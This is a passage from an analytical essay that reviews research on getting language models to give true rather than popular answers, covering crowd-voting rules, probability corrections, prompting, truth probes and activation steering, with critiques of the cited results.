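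Samples from one model also differ from a crowd of people because they all draw on the same knowledge. The 20 people in the Philadelphia example had learned something that the other 80 had not. When a model answers Canberra in 5 samples and Sydney in 20, the same parameters produced all 25 answers, and only the random choice of tokens differed. The predictions came from separate prompts, so they don't belong to either group of answers, and no informed minority's predictions can raise the average.

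Combining different models might supply a correct minority, but Denisov-Blanch and colleagues report that adding models mostly reproduced the same mistakes. They also found that whether an answer received more or fewer votes than predicted didn't reliably indicate whether it was correct. On some sets of questions, a surprisingly popular answer, meaning one with more votes than predicted, was more likely to be wrong.

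The models predicted votes much better than they judged truth. Their predicted vote shares correlated strongly with the actual ones, while their confidence correlated only weakly with accuracy. This skill at predicting votes works against the method, which relies on respondents who are unsure of the truth also being unsure of the vote. A respondent who could foresee the vote without knowing the truth would predict the actual share exactly, so the gap between predicted and actual shares would be zero. Any small gap that remained in practice would be noise.

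A model could predict other models' votes well by assuming that they will answer as it does, without any insight into them. Models often agree, including when they are wrong, so that assumption would usually be accurate.

### Questions chosen because models fail them

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues describe their HLE results in two incompatible ways. In the main text, they report that an inverted version of the method, which picks the answer that the ordinary method rejects, scored 80%. On questions with two answers, that means the ordinary method scored about 20%. But in an appendix, they write that the ordinary method "yields large gains" on HLE.

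Their tables settle the matter. The last two rows here follow from the first two, because reversing a yes-or-no answer turns every error into a right answer and every right answer into an error:

| Rule | HLE | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 18.9% | 73.6% |
| Surprisingly popular | 19.3% | 74.0% |
| Opposite of the majority | 81.1% | 26.4% |
| Opposite of surprisingly popular | 80.7% | 26.0% |

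The ordinary method made no large gain on HLE. It beat the majority for only one of the five models, Qwen3-235B, by 25.4% to 20.2%, a difference of about two questions. The appendix also wrongly reports that the method lowered accuracy on BoolQ. The researchers later presented the work at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, as *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning* (2026). Its summary claims no gain on any set and concludes that polling models usually doesn't make answers more truthful, which fits the tables.

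The inverted method does score 80%, but reversing a plain majority vote does just as well, so the predictions contributed nothing. Any rule that reverses the majority will score highly on questions that most models get wrong, and HLE consists of such questions by design.

Contributors to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) first tried each question on several leading models. A question that required an exact answer could go forward only if every model failed it, while a multiple-choice question could go forward even if one model answered it correctly. The 35 questions all required an exact answer of "yes" or "no", so the stricter rule applied to them. The version published in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), reports more than 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 produced a question that the models failed.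 It describes the low scores on the test as "partially by design".

At least some of the 35 questions must have a wrong answer that models in general tend to choose, which makes those questions consensually wrong for models. A question can also pass the filter by chance. If four models guess at random on a yes-or-no question, all four will be wrong one time in sixteen. But new models would still guess such a question right about half the time. The five models that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested came out after the filtering and were right only about 20% of the time. Nobody has polled people on the 35 questions, so we don't know which class they belong to for people.

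The other possibility is that the models were right and the answer key was wrong. The filter tends to keep such questions, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 as written, revised 1,143 and couldn't settle the remaining 689. Some revisions changed only the explanation of the answer, so these figures don't show how many answers were wrong. But correcting the items with a faulty question or answer raised the accuracy of eight leading models on them by 30 to 40 percentage points.

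A few errors in the answer key could greatly change the measured accuracy on a set of 35 questions. If the models matched the key on 7 questions and the key was wrong on another 7 that the models got right, their true accuracy would be 40% instead of 20%. The inverted method's score would also be too high, because it would include answers that matched the key's errors.

Even with a perfect key, the inverted method would be useful only to someone who already knew that most models were wrong. On BoolQ, it would be right 26% of the time. As with Koriat's pairs of people, the user has to know the class of the question before choosing the rule.

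### Weighting models by how often they agree

Ai, Pan and colleagues, in *Beyond Majority Voting*, report more success with a method they call "inverse surprising popularity". It is a vote in which some models count for more than others, and it doesn't pick the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer, as the name might suggest. Across many questions, the method calculates how often each model gives a certain answer when another model gives the same answer or a different one. It uses these rates instead of asking models for predictions.

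The original method subtracts from each answer's votes the number we would expect given the other models' answers. The inverse method subtracts the number we would expect if each of the other models had answered differently. Suppose there are two possible answers, and let *c* be the average rate at which a model agrees with the others across all the questions. In a majority vote, every model has the same weight, say ½. The original method gives each model a weight of 1 − *c*, and the inverse method gives it a weight of *c*.

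In an example from Ai and colleagues, two models are always right and two guess at random. The two good models agree with each other every time and with each guesser half the time, so their average rate is 2/3. The guessers' rate is 1/2. Suppose both guessers happen to choose the wrong answer:

| Rule | Weight of each good model | Weight of each guesser | Total for the true answer | Total for the false answer |
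|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Surprisingly popular | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Inverse surprising popularity | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 1.00 |

The original method gives extra weight to models that usually disagree with the rest. That makes sense if the majority relies on one misleading fact that everybody knows and the dissenters know something else, but here the dissenters are guessing. If models' errors are independent, models agree more often than chance only because they tend toward the correct answer, so a model that agrees with the others is probably accurate. Ai and colleagues therefore reverse the correction. They argue that the shared biases the original method exploits in human crowds are much weaker among models.

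They prove that the inverse method gives the true answer a larger average margin than a majority vote does, and that a majority vote gives it a larger one than the original method. For two answers and *N* models, the inverse method's advantage over a majority vote is

Σ (2x_i − 1)(2x_j − 1)² / (2(N − 1)),

where *x_i* is the share of questions that model *i* gets right and the sum covers every ordered pair of different models. The squared term can't be negative, so the sign depends on whether models are right more than half the time. Ai and colleagues assume that they do at least as well as chance. If every model were right less than half the time, the sum would be negative and the order of the three methods would reverse.

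Their second algorithm, *optimal weight*, uses each model's accuracy. On a question with *K* possible answers, a model that is right with probability *x* gets the weight

ln((K − 1)x / (1 − x)).

A model that does no better than chance gets a weight of zero. With two possible answers, a model that is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94, and one that is right 70% of the time gets 0.85. If one model of the first kind answers Canberra and two of the second kind answer Sydney, Canberra wins by 2.94 to 1.69. If the models' answers are independent given the true answer, no other rule that uses the same information is right more often. This rule can let a correct minority win if the models in it are known to be more accurate.

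Estimating accuracy normally requires questions with known answers, but Ai and colleagues estimate it from how often models agree. Suppose models A and B give the same answer to 74% of two-option questions, A and C to 58%, and B and C to 56%. If the models' errors are independent, two models with accuracies *x* and *y* agree with probability *xy* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*). Accuracies of 90% for A, 80% for B and 60% for C produce exactly these rates.

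On questions with two possible answers, accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40% produce the same rates of agreement between models as accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60%, so the models' answers alone can't show which set is correct. Assuming that models do at least as well as chance rules out the lower set. But on questions where most models agree on the wrong answer, the lower set would be the correct one.

Ai and colleagues also extend their theory to questions of varying difficulty, so that models can do badly on the same questions. In this extension, a model's accuracy on a hard question falls toward chance but never below it, so the extension does not cover questions that mislead models.

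### What the weights achieved

Ai and colleagues tested the rules on groups of four models, one each from the GPT, Qwen, Llama and Phi families. They used the multiple-choice test MMLU, along with UltraFeedback, where models predict which of two replies a rater prefers. A third task used data from the Indian nonprofit ARMMAN, and models had to predict which mothers would stop listening to its health messages. These are the results for the strongest model of each family:

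| Rule | MMLU | UltraFeedback | ARMMAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 89.3% | 72.2% | 85.2% |
| Inverse surprising popularity | 90.0% | 73.3% | 85.8% |
| Optimal weight, with estimated accuracies | 90.4% | 73.7% | 85.8% |
| Best single model | 91.0% | 73.1% | 85.3% |

The gains over a majority vote are small but consistent. Across 16 groups of models and three data sets, the inverse method beat the majority in 46 of 48 comparisons. The largest gain from any of the new rules was 14 percentage points. Of the three data sets, only MMLU tests factual knowledge. The best single model did better on MMLU than any combination, though a user without an answer key wouldn't know which model that was.

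The subset most relevant to a correct minority is MMLU-hard, which Ai and colleagues define as the 13,886 questions on which at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option. The majority was right on 17.2% of these questions, the inverse method on 18.7%, and optimal weight on 24.8%.

The gain probably comes from breaking ties rather than from recovering a correct minority. If two of four models share a wrong answer, the right answer can get at most two votes, so it can tie but not win. If a majority vote breaks ties at random, as in the paper's simulations, its 17.2% accuracy implies that the right answer was in a tie on about 34% of the questions. Optimal weight would then have chosen the right answer in about 72% of these ties, and the inverse method in about 54%. On the remaining questions, the right answer had one vote or none. The four models were similar enough in accuracy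 that a single correct model was unlikely to outweigh two wrong ones.

The inverse method is even less able to select a small minority's correct answer. With two possible answers, its weights range from ½ to 1, so a minority of less than a third can never win, just as in a vote weighted by people's confidence.

### Do the two sets of results conflict?

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues mainly polled one model many times and asked it for predictions, whereas Ai and colleagues polled different models once each and calculated the weights from the models' answers to thousands of questions. "Inverse" also has opposite meanings in the two papers. On the HLE questions, the inverted rule that scored 80% rejects the majority answer, while inverse surprising popularity would usually choose it and be wrong.

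In both papers, the original method has no useful advantage over a majority vote among models, but their conclusions differ on how far this generalizes. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that when errors are correlated, no rule based only on agreement, confidence or predicted popularity can reliably make answers more truthful. Weights based only on agreement did improve accuracy on MMLU, which counts against the broadest reading of that conclusion. The models there were right on most questions, and their errors differed enough for agreement to indicate skill. On questions where several models make the same mistake, every rule in both papers was wrong at least three-quarters of the time, except the reversals that require knowing in advance that the models are wrong.

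The original method needs a minority of models that answer correctly and predict that the others will be wrong, and neither experiment had one. A direct check would compare the predictions of models that answered correctly with those of the rest, on questions that most models get wrong. On questions about state capitals, people who rejected a statement expected much less support for it than people who accepted it did. If models that answer Canberra and models that answer Sydney make the same predictions, the correct models are not predicting that they are in a minority.

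A group that mixes old and new models might contain a correct minority. In the results published in *Nature*, GPT-4o was right on 2.7% of HLE questions and GPT-5 on 25.3%, so newer models can answer some questions that older ones get wrong. A newer model might also be able to predict which mistakes older ones tend to make. Neither paper tested this with the best models of 2026. The strongest model in Ai and colleagues' groups was GPT-4o, from 2024, and Denisov-Blanch and colleagues used five open models from 2025. The method would be most useful when nobody knows which model is much better than the others, because anyone who does know can just ask that model.

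### Predicting people's answers

Models may be better at predicting people's mistakes than those of other models. Their training text contains many remarks about common false beliefs, such as that Sydney is Australia's capital. It contains much less about how particular models answer, and nothing about models that came out later. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested only predictions about language models, so their results don't show how well models predict people.

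Predictions about people can't replace predictions about models in the method unless the votes also come from people. Suppose 80% of models give the same wrong answer to a question that people find easy, and the models correctly predict that only 5% of people will give it. The wrong answer has far more votes than predicted, but only because the votes come from models and the predictions are about people.

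There is some evidence that a model's predictions about people depend on the answer it takes to be its own. Psychologists call people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their choices the *false consensus effect*. In *People will agree what I think*, Choi, Hong and Kim (2024) tested language models for this effect with four stories from a classic 1977 study of it. In one story, a class votes on whether students will write their term papers alone or in groups of three. People in such studies choose an option and then estimate what percentage of the public would agree.

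The researchers tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, LLaMA 2 and Mixtral, and had each play 40 students. When the models could choose freely, they nearly always made the same choice in a given story. For example, GPT-4 preferred to write the paper alone in all 40 roles. This left no second group for comparison, so the researchers instead told the models which option they had chosen.

Claude 3 estimated that 60% of people would prefer to work alone when it was assigned that choice, and 40% when it was assigned the group. LLaMA 2 estimated 60% and 49%. GPT-4's estimates hardly differed on this story, but each of the four models showed an effect of the assigned choice on three of the four stories. The effect was generally weaker than in people, and prompting the models to reason repeatedly reduced it. Because the researchers assigned the choices, the models may partly have been repeating an option that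 the prompt had made prominent.

False consensus can make the surprisingly popular method useless. Suppose a share *v* of respondents give an answer, and everyone predicts that a share *m* will agree with their own answer, whichever it is. The average prediction for the first answer is *vm* + (1 − *v*)(1 − *m*), and its actual share exceeds this by

(1 − m)(2v − 1).

Unless *m* is 1, this is positive exactly when *v* is more than half, so the method always picks the majority's answer. Claude 3's estimates for the term paper fit this case, with *m* at 60%. The method needs people who are wrong to expect agreement and people who are right to expect disagreement.

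Choi and colleagues' stories have no right answers, so they can't show whether models have this asymmetry on questions of fact. The state-capital statements would be a better test, because researchers already know how many people accepted each one. They could ask models whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and what share of people would say it is. The most informative statements would be those that some models get right and others get wrong.

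### Predicted agreement as a warning

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest another use for models' skill at predicting votes. A system could use predicted agreement to flag questions on which a shared mistake would be likely to go unnoticed, rather than to choose an answer. It could then look up evidence, run a tool or ask a person to get information from outside the models, which a vote can't provide.

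Agreement alone would be an inefficient way to find errors, because models also agree when they are right. Suppose a group of models agrees on 900 of 1,000 questions and is wrong on 45 of them, and is split on the other 100 and wrong on 40. Checking all 900 agreed answers would find 45 errors, while checking the 100 split ones would find 40. A system that can check only a few answers should start with the disagreements, although it will miss more than half of the errors if it stops there.

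Flagging only the questions where a model predicts that most people would disagree with its answer would be more selective. If a model correctly names Canberra as Australia's capital and predicts that most people would say Sydney, this method identifies a question that misleads people. But it misses the question when the model answers Sydney and predicts that nearly everyone would agree, which is when the answer needs checking.

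## Can one model that gives the popular answer be made to give the true one?

Taking a vote among a model's answers can only help if the answers differ. If a model says in all 25 samples that the capital of Australia is Sydney, counting them won't reveal that it is Canberra. But the model may still have learned the true answer. It gives Canberra some probability, it may name Canberra if the question is worded differently, and its activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) may differ between true and false statements. Researchers have tried to use each of these.

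### Dividing by the probability without the question

Suppose someone asks a model which Dutch city is the seat of the national government. The answer is The Hague, but the model may prefer Amsterdam, partly because Amsterdam is the Dutch city it has seen most often in any context. Naman Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, proposed correcting for this by giving each response *r* to a question *q* the score

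τ(r, q) = P(r | q) / P(r | "?").

The numerator is the response's probability after the question. The denominator is its probability after a bare question mark, and the response with the highest score wins. The denominator can also use a version of the question without its key detail, such as "Which city in the Netherlands has the headquarters of Z?" With invented numbers, that version works like this:

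| Answer | Probability after the full question | Probability after the question about "Z" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| The Hague | 0.35 | 0.10 | 3.50 |
| Rotterdam | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

Mentioning the government makes The Hague 3.5 times as likely and Amsterdam slightly less likely, but Amsterdam is still the most likely answer.

The score resembles the surprisingly popular method, but it uses the model's probability for an answer instead of the actual vote share, and the model's probability for that answer without the question instead of the predicted vote share. The theorem behind the method doesn't apply here, because the probability without the question isn't anyone's prediction of how others will answer this question.

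By Bayes' rule, P(r | q) / P(r) equals P(q | r) / P(q), where P(r) is the response's probability without the question. Since P(q) is the same for every response, the score is highest for the answer that makes the question most likely. The Hague can therefore score higher than Amsterdam on a question about government, because text that mentions The Hague is more often about that subject.

Dividing an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a bare question mark helps when the wrong answer is just a famous name, but not when people often give that wrong answer to the question. Suppose we ask a model what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. It gives "You may develop arthritis" a probability of 0.02 after the question and 0.00001 after a bare question mark. For "Nothing harmful happens", the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.0001. The ratios are 2,000 and 100, so the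 false answer, which was twice as likely as the true one, now scores 20 times as high.

The correction can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.95 after a question about the capital of France and 0.01 without the question, its ratio is 95. If "Lyon" has probabilities of 0.02 and 0.0001, its ratio is 200, so the correction selects "Lyon".

### Results on TruthfulQA

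Goel tested the method on TruthfulQA with base models from the GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 families, which are now several generations old. The models didn't write answers. The method chose among the answers supplied with each question, and any true one counted as right. This table compares it with choosing the likeliest answer and with choosing the likeliest after averaging over tokens, which removes the penalty on long answers:

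| Model | Likeliest answer | Likeliest per token | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 36% | 36% | 52% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 34% | 54% | 58% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 43% | 55% | 59% |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 37% | 51% | 58% |

The 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 37% to 58%, but correcting for length alone had raised it to 51%. Taking a ratio also removes most of the length penalty, because a long answer is improbable both with and without the question. Length can't explain the gain for GPT-2 XL, because averaging over tokens changed nothing for that model.

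Random guessing would also have done better than choosing the likeliest answer. The average question has 7.6 answers, of which about 3.5 are true, so a random choice is right roughly 46% of the time. The ratio beat random guessing by about 12 percentage points with the largest model and by 5 with the smallest GPT-2.

Because TruthfulQA is weighted toward questions that models get wrong, any method that moves away from the most likely answer tends to improve the score. Suppose every question has the average number of true and false answers, and the most likely answer is right 37% of the time. A rule that rejects that answer and picks at random from the rest would be right about 47% of the time, a gain of 10 points without any information about the truth. Goel noticed a version of this problem, in which choosing the answer with the lowest probability in general, while almost ignoring the question,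 could appear to do even better on TruthfulQA.

With the 7-billion-parameter model, the ratio did about equally well whether the most likely answer was right or wrong. It was correct on 161 of the 281 questions where the most likely answer was right (57%) and on 313 of the 536 where that answer was wrong (58%). Always rejecting the most likely answer would have done well only on the second group.

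The results varied greatly by category. With the same model, accuracy rose from 33% to 73% on questions labeled "misconceptions", and from 4% to 74% on questions about confusing one person with another. Accuracy fell from 75% to 8% on "misinformation" and from 86% to 29% on "logical falsehood". Some categories have only a dozen or so questions, but these changes are too large to be noise.

In the "misinformation" category, the right answer is often "I have no comment". That reply suits any question equally well, so asking a particular one hardly raises its probability, and its ratio stays near 1. A detailed false answer repeats the question's subject, so it gets a much higher ratio. The method fails on the logical questions for a similar reason. One is whether all real numbers are real numbers. "No, all real numbers are not real numbers" is unlikely after that question but far less likely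 without it, so its ratio is high. Goel suggested ignoring answers whose probability after the question is below some minimum, but did not test this.

Goel also ran the method on two tests that models mostly pass, to check that it doesn't just reward unlikely answers. In COPA, the model picks which of two events is the more plausible cause or effect of another, and in Story Cloze it picks which of two endings fits a short story. Across seven models, the ratio raised accuracy in 12 of 14 comparisons, left it unchanged in one and lowered it by a point in the other. LLaMA-2 70B stayed at 88% on COPA, where reversing its answers would have scored 12%.

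This rules out the most serious concern. But both tests are about everyday plausibility, and their answer options aren't famous names, so they don't show whether the method would make a model name Lyon instead of Paris as the capital of France. An ordinary trivia test would be a better control because most of its right answers are famous.

### Correcting for fame

*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* describes a more elaborate correction. The researchers took 12,210 questions from four data sets, had GPT-4o write 20 wrong answers to each, and measured every answer's fame by its Wikipedia page views from 2015 to 2024. They built several four-option versions of each question, including one where all the wrong options were more famous than the right one and another where they were all less famous wherever possible.

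The correction, called PopDebias, multiplies each option's probability by

1 − b × (fame of the option / fame of the most famous option),

where *b* is an estimate of how strongly fame is biasing the model on that question. A small statistical model calculates *b* from the options' fame and the language model's confidence, after training on about 10% of the questions with known answers. In the paper's example, *b* is 0.732 and the right answer is C:

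| Option | Fame | Model's probability | Multiplier | Product | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.268 | 0.107 | 22% |
| B | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.523 | 0.131 | 27% |
| C | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.722 | 0.144 | 30% |
| D | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.682 | 0.102 | 21% |

A last step moves all four probabilities toward 25%, which lowers the model's confidence but doesn't change which option wins.

These are the average results for 22 open models with up to 32 billion parameters:

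| Version of the questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Random wrong options | 42.5% | 49.6% |
| All wrong options more famous | 43.8% | 75.8% |
| All wrong options less famous | 43.3% | 45.8% |
| Right answer is "none of the above" | 14.5% | 25.9% |

The 32-point gain in the second row is much less impressive than it looks, because the right answer in that version is always the least famous option. A rule that picked the least famous option without reading the question would score 100%. The 7-point gain with random wrong options is a fairer measure, though right answers tended to be obscure in that version too.

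The "before" column also undermines the paper's claim that fame systematically misleads models. On average, models were right just as often when the wrong options were more famous than the right one as when they were less famous. The paper reports that about 29% of the errors in the second version were on questions the same model answered correctly in the third. But since accuracy in the two versions was nearly equal, models must have answered about as many questions correctly in the second version and incorrectly in the third.

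Stronger models provide better evidence of an effect. On one data set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 65.1% of the time with random wrong options and 58.7% with more famous ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 62.8% to 55.4%. When the wrong options were less famous, both models scored about two points higher than with random ones. Some models do seem to miss questions they would otherwise get right when a wrong option is famous.

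Page views measure how famous a person or place is, not how many people hold a false belief. In one of the paper's examples, a model chose Marguerite of Valois over the right answer, Marie de' Medici, who gets about a third as many page views. Nobody has shown that people commonly make this mistake. The belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis involves no famous name. The correction might work for Sydney, which is more famous than Canberra and widely believed to be Australia's capital, but it would also penalize Paris for its fame when Paris is the right answer for France.

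### Asking differently

Changing the prompt is easier than changing probabilities, and works with any model. If models learn to imitate different kinds of writer, as Joshi and colleagues propose, a prompt that calls for an expert should produce the answer an expert would write. Lin and colleagues wrote such a prompt for TruthfulQA. In it, a Professor Smith has instructions to take each question literally, avoid common myths and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The last instruction makes the results hard to interpret, because much of GPT-3's gain from careful prompting came from noncommittal answers.

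Showing a model examples has worked better. In *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), Li, Patel and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B a selection of TruthfulQA questions with true answers before asking it new ones. The share of truthful answers rose from 32% to 50%, and a combined score for truthfulness and informativeness rose by about the same amount, so the model wasn't just declining to answer. But examples from the same test may also teach a model that the answer is usually "no".

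Warning a model that the popular answer may be wrong seems to do little. In the study of famous options, the researchers either gave four models this warning or told them to think through each option first. The paper reports gains of 0 to 4 points on the version with famous wrong options, but its detailed results also include two losses of more than 4 points, and the eight changes average only 0.4 points. The instruction to think first wasn't properly tested, because the researchers apparently read off each model's choice immediately after the prompt, before it could write any steps. Models that reason before answering may well respond differently.

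A more direct approach is to ask "What do most people believe is the capital of Australia?" and then "What is the capital in fact?" The first question lets the model state the popular answer separately from the true one. A model trained on many remarks about this mistake could answer "Sydney" to the first and "Canberra" to the second. No published study appears to have tested whether asking both questions in this order makes answers more truthful.

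The wording of the two-part prompt may suggest that the two answers should differ. A model asked what most people believe is the capital of France, and then what is true, might give a false second answer just because it differs from the first. Even a small rate of such errors would matter, because questions whose popular answer is true are much more common. Suppose that a model repeats a popular false answer to 50 of 1,000 questions and answers the other 950 correctly. If the two-part prompt corrects 20 of the 50 but makes 3% of the other 950 answers wrong, it removes 20 errors and adds about 28.

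A fair test would therefore include both classes of question, use a poll to sort them, and report corrections and new errors separately. It should also ask about the popular belief and the truth in separate conversations, because if the model answers "Canberra" when asked only for the truth, asking about the popular belief first didn't help.

### Reading a model's activations

A prompt still relies on what the model writes. A *probe* is a small classifier that uses the model's activations instead. To build one, researchers run the model on many statements that they know to be true or false and record its activations, usually at the last token. Each statement then has a list of numbers, *x*, and a label. The researchers fit a list of weights, *θ*, so that

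p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ·x + b))

is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. Here θ·x means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results, and *b* is a constant. If a statement's activations were 2 and −1, the weights 1.5 and 0.5, and *b* zero, the sum would be 2.5 and *p* would be 0.92. Real models have thousands of activations at each layer. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far a statement lies along it.

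This requires labels, which are hard to get when people are wrong about the answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, found a way to train a probe without them. They completed each yes-or-no question once with "yes" and once with "no", then looked for a direction in the activations that gave the two versions consistent probabilities of being true. Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, minimizes the average of

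[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes a probe that gives both versions a probability of 0.5. Before training, the researchers subtract the average activations of the "yes" versions from each "yes" version, and do the same for the "no" versions, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.

On ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. It was also more reliable when a prompt disrupted a model's answers. When the prompt began with a series of wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

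The second result is only weak evidence that a model can encode a right answer that it doesn't give. The prompt didn't mislead most of the models. Burns and colleagues also note that a series of correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the unusual format may have caused the drop. They mention common misconceptions as a reason to want such a probe, but their ten data sets test things such as the tone of film reviews and the topics of articles, not misconceptions.

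### Truth or somebody's opinion?

The probe's training objective doesn't separate truth from popular belief. For the question "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?", a probe for truth might give "yes" 0.1 and "no" 0.9, while a probe for what most people believe might give 0.9 and 0.1. In both cases the probabilities add up to 1 and the smaller one is 0.1, so both probes have a loss of 0.01.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this applies to any yes-or-no property of a question, however irrelevant. A probe then detects whichever property is most prominent in the activations. When they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews, many of the probes learned to detect the word instead of whether the review was positive.

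In another experiment, they told the model that Alice was an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copied, and gave each review a randomly chosen opinion from her. The probes predicted Alice's opinion and were no better than chance at classifying the review. In a third experiment, the prompt left out Alice's opinion of the text being classified. It included examples of her sorting other texts by topic, which she did correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the probes answered as Alice would. Those probes differed from the rest only in their random starting weights.

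Farquhar and colleagues point out that a model needs to keep track of what different groups believe, including their superstitions, to predict what they write. If so, a model's activations may contain "what most people think" as clearly as "what is true". The Alice experiment doesn't quite prove that models represent Alice's beliefs because, as the researchers acknowledge, the probe could have been detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one in the answer. The experiment about companies is harder to explain this way.

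They also tried these methods on TruthfulQA. With an ordinary prompt, accuracy was poor for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. It improved with the Professor Smith prompt, and also with the same instructions without the professor. So what the probes detected depended on the prompt, which the researchers had hoped to avoid by not relying on the model's answers.

### Changing the activations

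Li and colleagues used probes trained on labeled answers to change what a model writes. They paired TruthfulQA's questions with their true and false answers and trained a separate probe on each of LLaMA-7B's *attention heads*, the components that combine information from different parts of the text. The best probe classified 83% of new question-answer pairs correctly. Li and colleagues describe a gap of 40 percentage points between the probe's accuracy and that of the model's written answers.

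That comparison exaggerates the gap, because judging a finished answer is easier than producing one. A probe could also have learned to recognize the style of TruthfulQA's true answers, as Chandak and colleagues' small model did on a somewhat different task.

The intervention itself is simple. Li and colleagues took the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and calculated the direction from their average activation on false answers to their average on true ones. Each time the model produced a token, they pushed the activations of those heads in that direction. These are the results, with the multiple-choice column showing how often a true answer had the highest probability:

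| Model and method | Truthful | Truthful and informative | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6% | 30.5% | 25.7% |
| LLaMA-7B with intervention | 49.1% | 43.5% | 25.9% |
| LLaMA-7B with example answers | 49.5% | 49.5% | 32.5% |
| Alpaca | 32.7% | 32.5% | 27.8% |
| Alpaca with intervention | 66.6% | 65.1% | 31.9% |

Alpaca's combined score doubled. Shifting LLaMA-7B's activations in a random direction had little effect, so the direction matters. But the multiple-choice scores moved little, so the intervention changed what the models wrote much more than it changed which prepared answer they gave the highest probability. It may have led them to write more cautiously without making them favor true answers. For LLaMA-7B, showing example answers in the prompt worked better and needed no access to activations.

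The intervention slightly improved answers to ordinary questions. With the directions learned from TruthfulQA, LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on questions people had typed into Google, and from 89.6% to 91.1% on trivia. A method that only pushed the model away from popular answers should have lowered both scores.

### Probes in 2025 and 2026

Recent work makes it less certain that probes detect truth. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers gave a model false claims in a prompt or trained it on documents that asserted them. Standard truth probes then classified these claims as more like true statements than false ones. Models also learn popular misconceptions from documents that assert them, so a probe may well classify those as true too. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) acknowledges that such probes probably capture an overlap between widely accepted beliefs and facts.

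*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) offers some evidence on beliefs that were once common. The researchers had models play historical figures and applied probes to false statements that people of the time would have accepted, such as that a luminiferous aether carries light waves. They scaled the probe scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. After they trained Llama 3.3 70B to play these characters, the old beliefs scored 0.43, while true statements that people of the time also accepted scored 0.86. The model spoke in character almost every time, but when challenged it defended the old beliefs only 14% of the time.

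Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that role-play is shallow, because the training raised the score of the old beliefs by only 0.05. But this implies that the old beliefs scored about 0.38 before the training, so the probe already scored them as considerably truer than ordinary falsehoods. These beliefs may be subtler than the falsehoods used to set the scale. Alternatively, as the researchers acknowledge, the probes may partly measure how likely a statement is to appear in text, which would make them least reliable on popular errors.

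Another difficulty is the choice of training questions. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that a probe can fail even when the truth is present in the activations in a simple form. If the true answer is always the one the instructions call for in the training data, the probe can't learn to distinguish the two. The same must hold for popularity. A probe trained only on questions whose popular answer is true, such as the capital of France, can't learn to separate truth from popularity. A probe for truth therefore needs training questions whose popular answer is false. Koriat defended trick questions with the same argument.

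A probe may also track the answer the model has committed to. *Not One Belief* (2026) trained a probe on a model's first answers and kept it fixed while the user continued the conversation. In one small Qwen model, the probe's output moved with the answer the model kept. The paper also cites earlier findings that probes transfer poorly between data sets and that a model may encode the right answer while giving a wrong one.

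*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests whether eight earlier probes can recover a model's usual answer while the model plays a character who denies the facts. The researchers discarded every question that the model normally gets wrong. That makes sense for detecting lies, but it excludes the cases in which a model's usual answer is a popular error.

The missing test would use questions that both people and the model usually get wrong. Researchers would train a probe on other questions of both classes and check whether it favors the true answers on the test questions. They would need to balance the answers for length and negation, and include enough popular true beliefs to detect a probe that has only learned to reject familiar-sounding answers.

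Even a probe that passed would be hard to use on a good model. Suppose a model answers 95% of two-option questions correctly, a probe is right on 83%, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on about 20% of the questions, and the model will be right in about four out of five of those disagreements. Always following the probe would correct some wrong answers to misleading questions but introduce about four times as many errors on other questions.

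## Can training reward a model for a true answer that few others give?

Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia answers Sydney in 70% of its samples and Canberra in 30%. Developers who know the answer can reward "Canberra", and training will make it more likely. Developers who don't know it need a reward that works without an answer key. The simplest is agreement with the model's most common answer.

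### Rewarding the majority answer

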